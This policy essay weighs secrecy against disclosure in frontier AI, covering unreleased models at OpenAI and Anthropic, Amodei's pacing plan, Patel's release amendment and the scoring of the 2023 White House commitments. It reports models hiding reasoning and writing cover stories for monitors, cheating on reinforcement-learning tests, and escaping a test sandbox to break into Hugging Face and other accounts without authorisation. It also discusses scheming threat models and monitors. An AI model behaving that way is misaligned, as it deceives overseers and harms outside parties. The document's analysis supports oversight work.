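Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the main safety argument for keeping algorithms and code secret. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the frontier. Suppose an otherwise finished AI needs six more months of safety work. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would lose it by doing the work, possibly to someone less careful.

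The risk grows with the number of competitors. If each of ten rivals had an independent 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%. Bostrom argues that if safety measures made an AI run a hundred times slower, only a developer with a comfortable lead could use them without falling behind.

This argument hardly applies to Kokotajlo's 2025 proposals, which keep the weights secret and don't require the release of code. But some readers of his essay replied that scores and access would also help rivals. A good result shows which line of research works and helps competitors persuade investors to fund the same research. Rivals could also train their own models on the answers of a more advanced one, a technique called distillation.

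These readers also doubted that the Manhattan Project comparison applies between American companies, which probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the United States. So even if Kokotajlo is right that China will find out anyway, disclosure could still speed up an American competitor. The central disagreement is perhaps over how much it would speed them up, which would be hard to measure in advance.

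Another worry is that a general rule of openness would pass information from careful developers to reckless ones, if the companies that guard their secrets best also spend the most on safety. But one reader thought that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is going on, while the public lacks a credible source and can dismiss reports of rapid progress as hype. If so, disclosure would mainly inform the public rather than rivals.

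Among ten thousand researchers, a few might also want to misuse the model, for example to get help with a biological weapon. One suggestion was to limit how much each person can use the model and have humans, assisted by AI, check about one transcript in a thousand. If the reviewers chose transcripts at random, someone who needed twenty conversations would have only a 2% chance of having any of them read. Automated screening would therefore have to pick out suspicious transcripts, which is harder if the researchers' legitimate work involves asking for dangerous things.

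Theft is a concern even if the weights stay secret, because a public leaderboard shows thieves which company is worth robbing. Kokotajlo thinks company leaders and officials exaggerate the harm from disclosure, because hostile governments will already know most of what is disclosed. This argument is weaker for criminal groups, which have no intelligence service. A safety case could also describe the company's defences in too much detail, or explain a dangerous method to show that a model won't help with it. A company could withhold those passages from the public, but outsiders would then have to trust it to withhold only what was dangerous.

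Bostrom does not favour secrecy about everything. He thinks outsiders may be especially useful for safety work, because developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capability. They can see when a system fails at a task, but a dangerous system may look fine for a long time. Outsiders may also care more about the public good. Bostrom allows that an exceptionally careful group might do worse by letting others in, but warns that most groups will think they are exceptional.

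He expects openness about algorithms to make it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of AI. But it would also mean that more parties have to agree before a global problem can be solved. One reader doubted that Kokotajlo's kind of openness would prevent a concentration of power, since whoever chooses the AGI's goals still decides what it does. The public can watch that decision and object to it, but needs some way to change it, such as a law or a court.

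### Two secretive companies

The strongest example of deliberate secrecy is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded with two others in June 2024. Its founders argued that selling no products before superintelligence would protect their safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Bostrom's argument about a comfortable lead is similar, since a lead would also give developers time for safety. But the company also gives up the outside scrutiny that comes with a public release.

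Sutskever later gave some weight to this objection. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in a November 2025 podcast interview whether the company still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he said "maybe". He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time and because he saw value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people could see what it does. He also said that even a company that went straight to superintelligence would release it gradually. A gradual release would give outsiders something to test, but the company would still decide when it began and could use the system internally for as long as it liked before then.

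Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, shows how a more open company can become secretive. In 2017, Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google and other large companies regularly published their latest work. He expected publishing to help with recruitment, because talented researchers want to build a reputation. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Current and former staff said that generative AI papers the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication. The company said its teams could still publish and contribute to research.

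Bostrom's argument could justify a six-month wait, since the delay keeps a new method from rivals for a while, although the staff described the motive as commercial. They also said the company was reluctant to publish papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. Concern about a close race does not justify this reluctance, because a paper about a model's weaknesses gives a rival little help in building a better one. Such a paper is also the sort of evidence the public would need to judge a safety case.

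### What each argument covers

In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which should be closed. Kokotajlo and Bostrom agree on more of these aspects than their general positions suggest.

| What a company could disclose | Main reason to disclose it | Main reason to keep it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone can study the model | Anyone can misuse it, and rivals get it free |
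| Algorithms and code | Small groups are less likely to monopolise AI | Rivals catch up, so the leader can't afford to pause |
| Internal capability scores | The public and governments can prepare | Close rivals may race harder |
| Monitored access to internal models | Many more people look for faults | Misuse, and rivals learning from the answers |
| Safety methods and the safety case | Others can use the methods and find mistakes | Some details reveal dangerous methods or defences |
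| Goals and decision-making | Outsiders can object to a grab for power | Embarrassment and possible interference |

The case for keeping weights secret is strong, and Kokotajlo accepts it. Bostrom calls openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and how it makes decisions. Both men therefore support disclosing much of what a company would need to show to prove that it takes safety seriously. A company can't cite the danger of a close race as a reason to hide who may give orders to its AGI.

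The timing of openness matters most for algorithms. A company could publish freely while AGI is far away and stop when it gets close, which would give the world the early benefits of openness without making the race closer in its final stage. But Bostrom points out that if everyone knows the company can stop, its early openness isn't a credible promise to share AGI later.

Kokotajlo and Bostrom disagree mainly about disclosing capabilities. Kokotajlo wants the public to know how good the best internal models are, while Bostrom expects that this would help people prepare but might also worsen the race. Kokotajlo's view is stronger if rivals can already guess how good the models are and only the public can't. Companies sometimes disclose capabilities voluntarily when the news is good. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI revealed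 that an unreleased model more powerful than its Astra model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Rivals learned from this that OpenAI was further ahead than its products showed. A rule like Kokotajlo's would also cover results that a company would prefer not to announce.

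## The unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than any they offered to the public. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these people, many employees no longer believed that the companies could release the models safely.

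They disagreed about what to do instead. Some proposed reserving future frontier models for internal deployment, perhaps giving outsiders access only through products for business, science or mathematics. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

The sources said the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. A capable model can learn to cheat if cheating earns a higher reward. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for whoever is monitoring them.

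OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company disputed the gap in the replies Mills quoted.

Anonymous sources can't establish how many employees "many" means, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But some senior staff have said similar things under their own names. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, Axios reported. The evidence of how capable the hidden models are is better, because the companies have published some of their results.

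### Dating the gap

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an employee had asked an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's AI model, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the 41.6% that mathematicians had previously proved. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

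In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the whole Riemann hypothesis. The proof takes up more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Alpöge published it as millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

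An outsider can run that check without trusting Anthropic or needing access to the model, so the proof is much better evidence than a company's description of its own system. The proof shows that Anthropic has a model that can do extraordinary mathematics, at least with an expert's help. It doesn't show how a public version of Claude would have done with the same help, and it is no evidence that the model is safe.

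For three unreleased models, public records give at least a rough date.

| Unreleased model | In existence by | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Internal Model 1" | May or June 2026 | OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, after it had broken into another company's systems |
| Anthropic's research version of Claude | 10 August 2026 | Anthropic published its result on the Riemann hypothesis |
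| An OpenAI model stronger than GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI announced a proof five days after releasing Astra |

The public therefore learned of Internal Model 1 between three and twelve weeks after its training began. The public never got access, because OpenAI had not built the model for release. Anthropic still had an unreleased research Claude in late November, 15 weeks after its August announcement. If this was the same model, it had gone unreleased for at least 15 weeks, but it may have been a newer one.

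The third case shows how quickly a public model can fall behind. OpenAI announced the stronger model's Millennium Prize proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, only five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The proof must have taken some time to produce, so OpenAI probably had the stronger model, or was close to having it, when it released Astra.

Each date shows only that the model existed by then, so the real delays could be longer. The dates fit Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months between a capability and its announcement, but they are too rough to confirm it. In two of the three cases, the company revealed its model to announce a success. The third, Internal Model 1, became public because it had caused harm.

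### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. It called in forensic specialists, told the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

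The company did not know which model was behind the attack. It suggested someone might have tricked a commercial model into helping, or used an open-weight model without restrictions. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from a group of its own models, which it had been testing.

The fullest first-hand account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, and had deliberately left off some of the safeguards in its public products. The models got out of their isolated test environment and searched the internet for answers to the test. Internal Model 1 was responsible for most of the intrusion into Hugging Face. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

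In an update to its statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had entered four accounts on four online services besides Hugging Face, and a few more during other tests. An executive at the cloud company Modal Labs confirmed that the agents had used a customer's vulnerable system, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI said that its own customers' data was unaffected.

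No human had told the models to attack anyone. Some of them wrote in their reasoning that they were probably acting without authorisation, but carried on. OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. Later, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it explained that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and called this the most severe activity of its kind that it had found from its models.

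OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening in its own systems. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how significant this was. The intrusion into Hugging Face began a few days later. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure, and staff connected the alert to the intrusion the next day.

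OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour, and they published 91 pages of analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that their brief covered only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but excludes the warning signs in May and June and the last six days of activity inside OpenAI. The public depends mostly on OpenAI's own report for the events outside that period.

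OpenAI shut down Internal Model 1 and restricted access to it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced a pause in training. In an interview that the blogger Mowshowitz quotes, Altman also said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger run on hold while it added safeguards.

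The harm to Hugging Face seems to have been fairly limited, but the incident shows that a model can hurt outsiders before its developer releases it. A safety check at release would not have helped, since OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

### Why release is the wrong time to check

METR had warned about this a year and a half earlier, in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that companies borrowed their approach to testing from consumer products. A car maker crash-tests a car before selling it because the car mainly endangers the people who will use it, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

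METR describes several ways this could happen. Someone could steal the model and remove its safeguards. Employees could misuse it, or a few of them could decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, and might sabotage research or copy itself to other computers. This last danger can arise during training, before there is a finished model to test.

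Stopping internal use would end some of these risks but not the risk of theft, which lasts as long as the company keeps the weights. METR therefore wants developers to secure the models they have before they train more powerful ones. It also recommends forecasting a model's abilities before training, testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and monitoring the model while staff use it. METR still supports testing before release, which can prevent harm from malicious customers.

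Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published its primer on internal deployment three months after METR's essay. In it, Stix and colleagues explain that an internal model may be more dangerous than the public version because it may have fewer safeguards and more permissions, and because the company may give it unusually sensitive work, especially research on future AI.

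Stix and colleagues worry mainly about a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company used such a model to automate AI research, the model could gain access to more and more resources and even influence the safety work meant to expose it. They also consider a company whose models follow instructions. Rapid, secret progress could give that company enough economic and political power to threaten democracy before anyone outside noticed.

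"AI Behind Closed Doors" recommends that safety frameworks explicitly cover internal deployment and require tests for scheming before staff start using a model. A company would decide who may use the model and for what, and an internal board would oversee those decisions. Selected government agencies would receive information about the model's capabilities and safeguards and prepare emergency plans with the company.

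Much of this would stay confidential, which would protect trade secrets but leave the public dependent on the agencies. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts, stated that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Stix and colleagues, who quote the report, add that companies might be using their best models with minimal scrutiny, but that no public evidence points either way. The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence, though only about one company and one series of tests. How closely companies supervise the everyday use of unreleased models in research is a separate question that new laws might address.

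### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, who had called for a slower pace in September, proposed such a law on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build it. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks companies need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

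The plan has five parts and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the first four at length, and *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises all five.

- A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
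- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Embedded evaluators would check whether a company's safety practices were adequate and whether it followed them.
- A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
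- Once models reached certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

Most of these rules would apply long before release, so the plan answers much of METR's criticism. The waiting period deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then build better ones. It would give people time to study a new model before it could influence the next one. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, where models design their successors without human involvement or understanding. He does not want to ban all use of AI in building models, since companies have used it for years to write code and filter data.

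Amodei also wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new rules. The plan needs Congress to act, and Democrats are due to take control of both houses in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that they might still face resistance from the White House.

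Anthropic has announced some voluntary steps. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also postponed the first large stage of its next model's training from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay and that the time would go mainly towards protecting the weights and improving alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of the dozens who had already moved. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the automatic filters that detect attempts at misuse.

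Parekh reports that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. An outsider could notice a new general release, but only people inside the company can see when a training run ends or what a model does over the next 14 days. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier, and it can use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. Some of that work could make later models more capable, for example by teaching them to follow instructions more reliably.

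### How much time the waits would buy

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes for the sake of argument that the critical period of self-improvement lasts six more generations of Claude, which would bring the total delay to 84 days. Even that probably overstates the delay, since people and older models can continue the research while the newest model is held back.

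Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate the actual delays. They give median figures and warn that the uncertainty is large.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continues throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

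The estimate for the legal wait generously assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, but companies could argue that many improvements were not significant enough to count.

They estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although they think this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Anthropic may lose much of its lead over OpenAI in six weeks while the arrival of dangerous AI hardly changes, because Anthropic's other research and its rivals' work continue.

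Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He expects this to require an international agreement, because the United States is not that far ahead of China.

### Patel's amendment

Under Amodei's proposed law, a company could keep a new model to itself for 60 to 90 days and then use it to build a stronger one, without ever releasing either. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host who had interviewed Sutskever a year earlier, wants to prevent this. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes that a company be allowed to use a model to build its successor only after the model has been available to the public for at least 90 days.

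He expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule. As research speeds up, a three-month delay will mean a larger difference in ability. Releases also take work that doesn't advance AI research, such as designing an interface, dealing with lawyers, and training the model to make presentations. If each new model threatened more jobs, a release could also provoke the public or the government. Income from selling access would matter less by comparison, as Stix and colleagues had argued.

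This is close to Kokotajlo's forecast, but Patel's explanation depends less on a plan to deceive, since a company could become secretive simply because releasing models had become a nuisance. Patel argues that mandatory release would alert the public, help researchers find alignment problems, and make it harder for one company to gain overwhelming power.

The amendment would not require a company to release every model, or to release one immediately after training. The company could first add safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use its Mythos model for such research only if the public also had Fable, a released version of Claude.

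Patel answers the objection that some models may be too dangerous to release by arguing that a company that can't trust a model with the public certainly shouldn't trust it to build the next one. He compares using such a model internally to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it is too dangerous for the park. In his view, the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

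### Where Patel's argument holds

Patel has a strong case if the danger comes from the model itself. A model that hides its reasoning from monitors is at least as dangerous inside the company as outside. It might corrupt the training data for its successor or leave weaknesses in the systems meant to contain it. A company that kept such a model from the public but let it do AI research would be protecting people from the smaller risk. OpenAI's tests support Patel's argument, because the models caused harm without any malicious user.

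The risk of misuse, by contrast, depends on who has access to the model. Fifty trustworthy researchers might have no trouble with a model that does exactly what its user asks and has no goals of its own, but among millions of customers, a few would want to use it to make a weapon. The company would need safeguards that withstood constant attack before it could release the model, but much weaker ones to use it internally. A model could therefore meet the requirements for internal research without meeting those for release.

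The risk of misuse depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose the safeguards fail once in every 100,000 attempts to get dangerous help. The chance of at least one success is 0.01% with ten malicious attempts inside the company, and about 39% with 50,000 attempts by the public. Internal misuse is still possible, as METR warned, and one employee with privileged access could do more damage than most customers. But a company can screen its employees and read their logs far more thoroughly than it can with members of the public.

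Patel also answers this, arguing that if a company's monitors can't catch its model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be relied on to catch a group of rogue AI agents in its data centre. This is a fair warning, but the tasks differ. A person seeking a weapon disguises the request, and the model may not realise what it is helping with, whereas a rogue agent is itself trying to deceive the monitor. Monitors that fail at one task may well fail at the other, but a company would have to test them on both to know.

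The reason a company gives for holding a model back therefore matters. Anthropic says it is waiting for better misuse classifiers, which is compatible with careful internal use of the model. Altman spoke of misalignment in OpenAI's unreleased models, which is a much stronger reason not to use them for research. The employees who spoke to Mills described control problems at both companies. If they are right, Patel's argument applies to Anthropic too, whatever its reason for pausing releases.

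### What rivals would gain

Public release would also let competitors use the model in their own research or, as readers of Kokotajlo's essay feared, train their models on its answers. A foreign company, which American law does not bind, could do this during the 90 days the model's maker had to wait.

Patel proposes that public models refuse to do frontier AI research. This works only if the refusals hold up against well-funded rivals, who could disguise their requests as ordinary programming. He acknowledges the worry that determined users will get around a model's refusals to help with a weapon, and rivals could use the same tricks. Refusals would also do little to stop a competitor from learning from the model's harmless answers.

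How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a wait sets them back about two months, as Lifland's model suggests for Amodei's version, they would lose between a sixth and a third of that lead. Patel's version would probably set them back further, because it adds the time needed to prepare a release and lets rivals benefit from the model. American companies would lose less ground to each other, provided the law bound them all and stopped them from using each other's models to get around the wait.

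The amendment could also push companies to cut safety testing short. If a model needs 40 days of work on its safeguards, a company under a 90-day version of Amodei's wait can do that work during the wait and test for another 50 days without losing any time. Under Patel's amendment the wait starts only at release, so the company can't use the model to build a successor until day 130, and every extra week of testing delays the successor by a week. A company in a close race would be tempted to release early, as C1 does in GoodAI's hasty future, unless independent testers had to approve the release first. The testing in Amodei's plan could provide that approval, so the amendment is safer as an addition to the plan than on its own.

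Neither waiting period would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing Internal Model 1 at the time, not using it to build a successor, and both proposals allow testing from the first day. Amodei's requirement to assess the risks before training might have helped, if the assessors had asked whether the test environment could contain the model. An embedded evaluator might also have helped, if they had heard in May that agents were reaching the internet and been free to tell someone outside the company.

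## The 2023 White House commitments and how companies scored

Amodei's plan requires a federal law, and until Congress passes one, the American public depends heavily on AI companies' promises. Researchers have looked especially closely at eight voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023.

### The eight commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the commitments, on 21 July 2023 (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

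The table summarises the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The last column shows how many yes-or-no indicators researchers later used to score each one.

| Commitment | Main promise | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangerous weaknesses | 3 |
| 2. Information sharing | Work towards sharing safety information with governments and other companies | 4 |
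| 3. Weight security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | 3 |
| 4. Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 |
| 5. Watermarking | Help people tell whether AI made a picture or recording | 4 |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish new models' abilities, limits and safety test results | 7 |
| 7. Research on social risks | Study problems such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 4 |
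| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 |

The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text sets no penalty for breaking the commitments and names no one to check whether companies keep them.

The commitments also leave a large gap for secret research. The public reports in the sixth commitment and the detailed testing programme in the first cover only models that a company releases. OpenAI could therefore have said nothing publicly about Internal Model 1, which it never planned to release, without breaking its promise to report. The third commitment does cover unreleased models, but it is a promise to protect them from theft. Under the second, a company might tell a government or a rival about a hidden model's dangerous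 abilities, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

Even among released models, it is unclear which ones the commitments cover. In the July version, promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If that frontier moves as AI improves, a company that always stays slightly behind the leader would never have a model that these promises cover. The September version instead compares a new model with the company's own most advanced one.

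### How the researchers scored a promise

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned each of 30 short excerpts from the commitments into an indicator. A company got a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the excerpt described, and no point otherwise.

The researchers used documents available by 31 December 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that companies would control their own scores by deciding what to publish. Two researchers independently gave each of the 480 scores. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

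Anthropic's score on weight security shows how this worked. Wang and colleagues explain it in an appendix:

- *Cybersecurity for the weights: yes.* Anthropic had written that it was introducing measures to protect its weights, including two-party controls, which stop one person from acting alone.
- *A programme to detect insider threats: yes.* Anthropic's safety framework mentions one.
- *Access only for staff who need it: no.* The framework describes tools for managing access but doesn't specifically say that they restrict access to the weights.

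Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, and no company scored higher. It probably missed the third point because of how it worded its framework, since a company with two-party controls is unlikely to let any employee open the weights. The other two points are based on Anthropic's own description of its security, which the researchers could not inspect. A company's score could therefore be lower or higher than its actual practices deserve.

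### The results

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The average score was 53.3% in the results section of the final published version, 54% in its abstract, and 52% or 53% in other versions.

Companies did worst on weight security, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The results section gives 22.9% instead, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored more than two out of three.

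Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. Both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body at the time, examine their models directly. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, but they would presumably have done this anyway because it helps sell the models. A high score therefore doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

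The average score for watermarking was 92%, but half the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures, and the researchers gave them full marks by default. Cohere got 4 of its 13 points this way, and its score would fall from 43% to 35% if watermarking were excluded.

The researchers also gave companies credit for helpful steps that their other actions worked against. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Other decisions look harsh. For example, Apple got no point for reporting safety evaluations, even though the explanation beside that score describes evaluations it had reported.

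A yes-or-no indicator also can't show how well a company did something. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming. But according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower had told the *Washington Post* that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues did not count press reports as evidence, so these accounts could not affect OpenAI's score.

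### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken it or kept it without telling anyone, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

The sixth commitment is a partial exception, because it is a promise to publish. Amazon, for example, described how it had tested its Nova models for weaknesses but didn't give the results, which a report should include under the commitment. This looks like a broken promise, but Amazon could reply that the July text didn't cover Nova because it was not ahead of the industry frontier.

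For the other commitments, a zero should count more against a company when more of the careful companies disclose what they do. Suppose 50 out of 100 companies protect their weights well, and the careless ones never claim to.

| Careful companies that disclose their measures | Silent companies | Chance that a silent company is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 (10 careful, 50 careless) | 17% |
| 10 | 90 (40 careful, 50 careless) | 44% |

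Silence is a bad sign in the first case, but an outsider can learn very little from it in the second, because the chance was 50% to begin with. Only 5 of the 16 companies had disclosed anything that earned a point for weight security, so a zero there is fairly weak evidence of carelessness.

Companies have some reason to call the study's reliance on public evidence a flaw. They promised to publish evidence only in the sixth commitment. Wang and colleagues accept that too much detail about security could help a thief, and that a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government or another company. These are serious problems if the aim is to find out whether companies behaved well, and OpenAI's first place does not prove that it was the safest of the 16.

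One purpose of the commitments was to earn the public's trust. Four researchers went through hundreds of documents and found adequate evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised, even when they took the companies at their word. This finding concerns the commitments themselves and matters more than the ranking, because if specialists can't find out whether a company has kept a promise, ordinary customers can't either.

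Better-written promises would remove some of the doubt. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show success. They also suggest that companies report what they did about each promise, perhaps six months after signing. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments with its actions. If every company had to publish such a report, silence would become much more informative, as in the first row of the table. But the reports would still be the companies' own accounts, not verification.

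### A quick first step

Several defenders of the commitments told Transformer that they were a good first step, because companies could agree to them faster than Congress could pass a law and policymakers could watch possible rules being tried out. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice-president for public policy, said they had served as a foundation for work with governments around the world. The White House itself had called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

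Critics replied that companies could keep to the letter of the commitments while doing little. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of them. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, paid outsiders to report faults, as described in the fourth commitment, but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The commitment was worded so vaguely that their programmes arguably still met it.

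Defending the voluntary commitments as a first step was reasonable in 2023, when the alternative was probably nothing for a year or more. That defence is weaker now, because the next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed some requirements, and the accord that companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

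The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a second measure, scores companies on how much they disclose, whether or not they promised to. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators about their flagship foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both the Index and the White House study, so the two are not fully independent.

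The fall from 58 to about 40 exaggerates how much companies changed. The Index team kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones. It also made some indicators stricter. A company used to get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for.

The set of companies changed as well. The four companies scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions lost just five or six points on average. Seven of the nine scored lower, with Mistral down 37 points and Meta down 29, but IBM rose 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose 16.

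Individual answers are better evidence that some companies became more secretive. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and AI21 Labs disclosed how much data it trained its model on, but neither did so in 2025. Meta had disclosed the type and number of chips it used, but for its newer model it disclosed only the type. The Index team chose these examples to illustrate a decline, so they can't show how common such changes were.

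Six companies appear in both the White House study and the last two editions of the Index.

| Company | White House commitments | Index, 2024 | Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 49 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 77% | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 67% | 41 | 39 |
| Meta | 67% | 60 | 31 |
| IBM | 53% | 64 | 95 |

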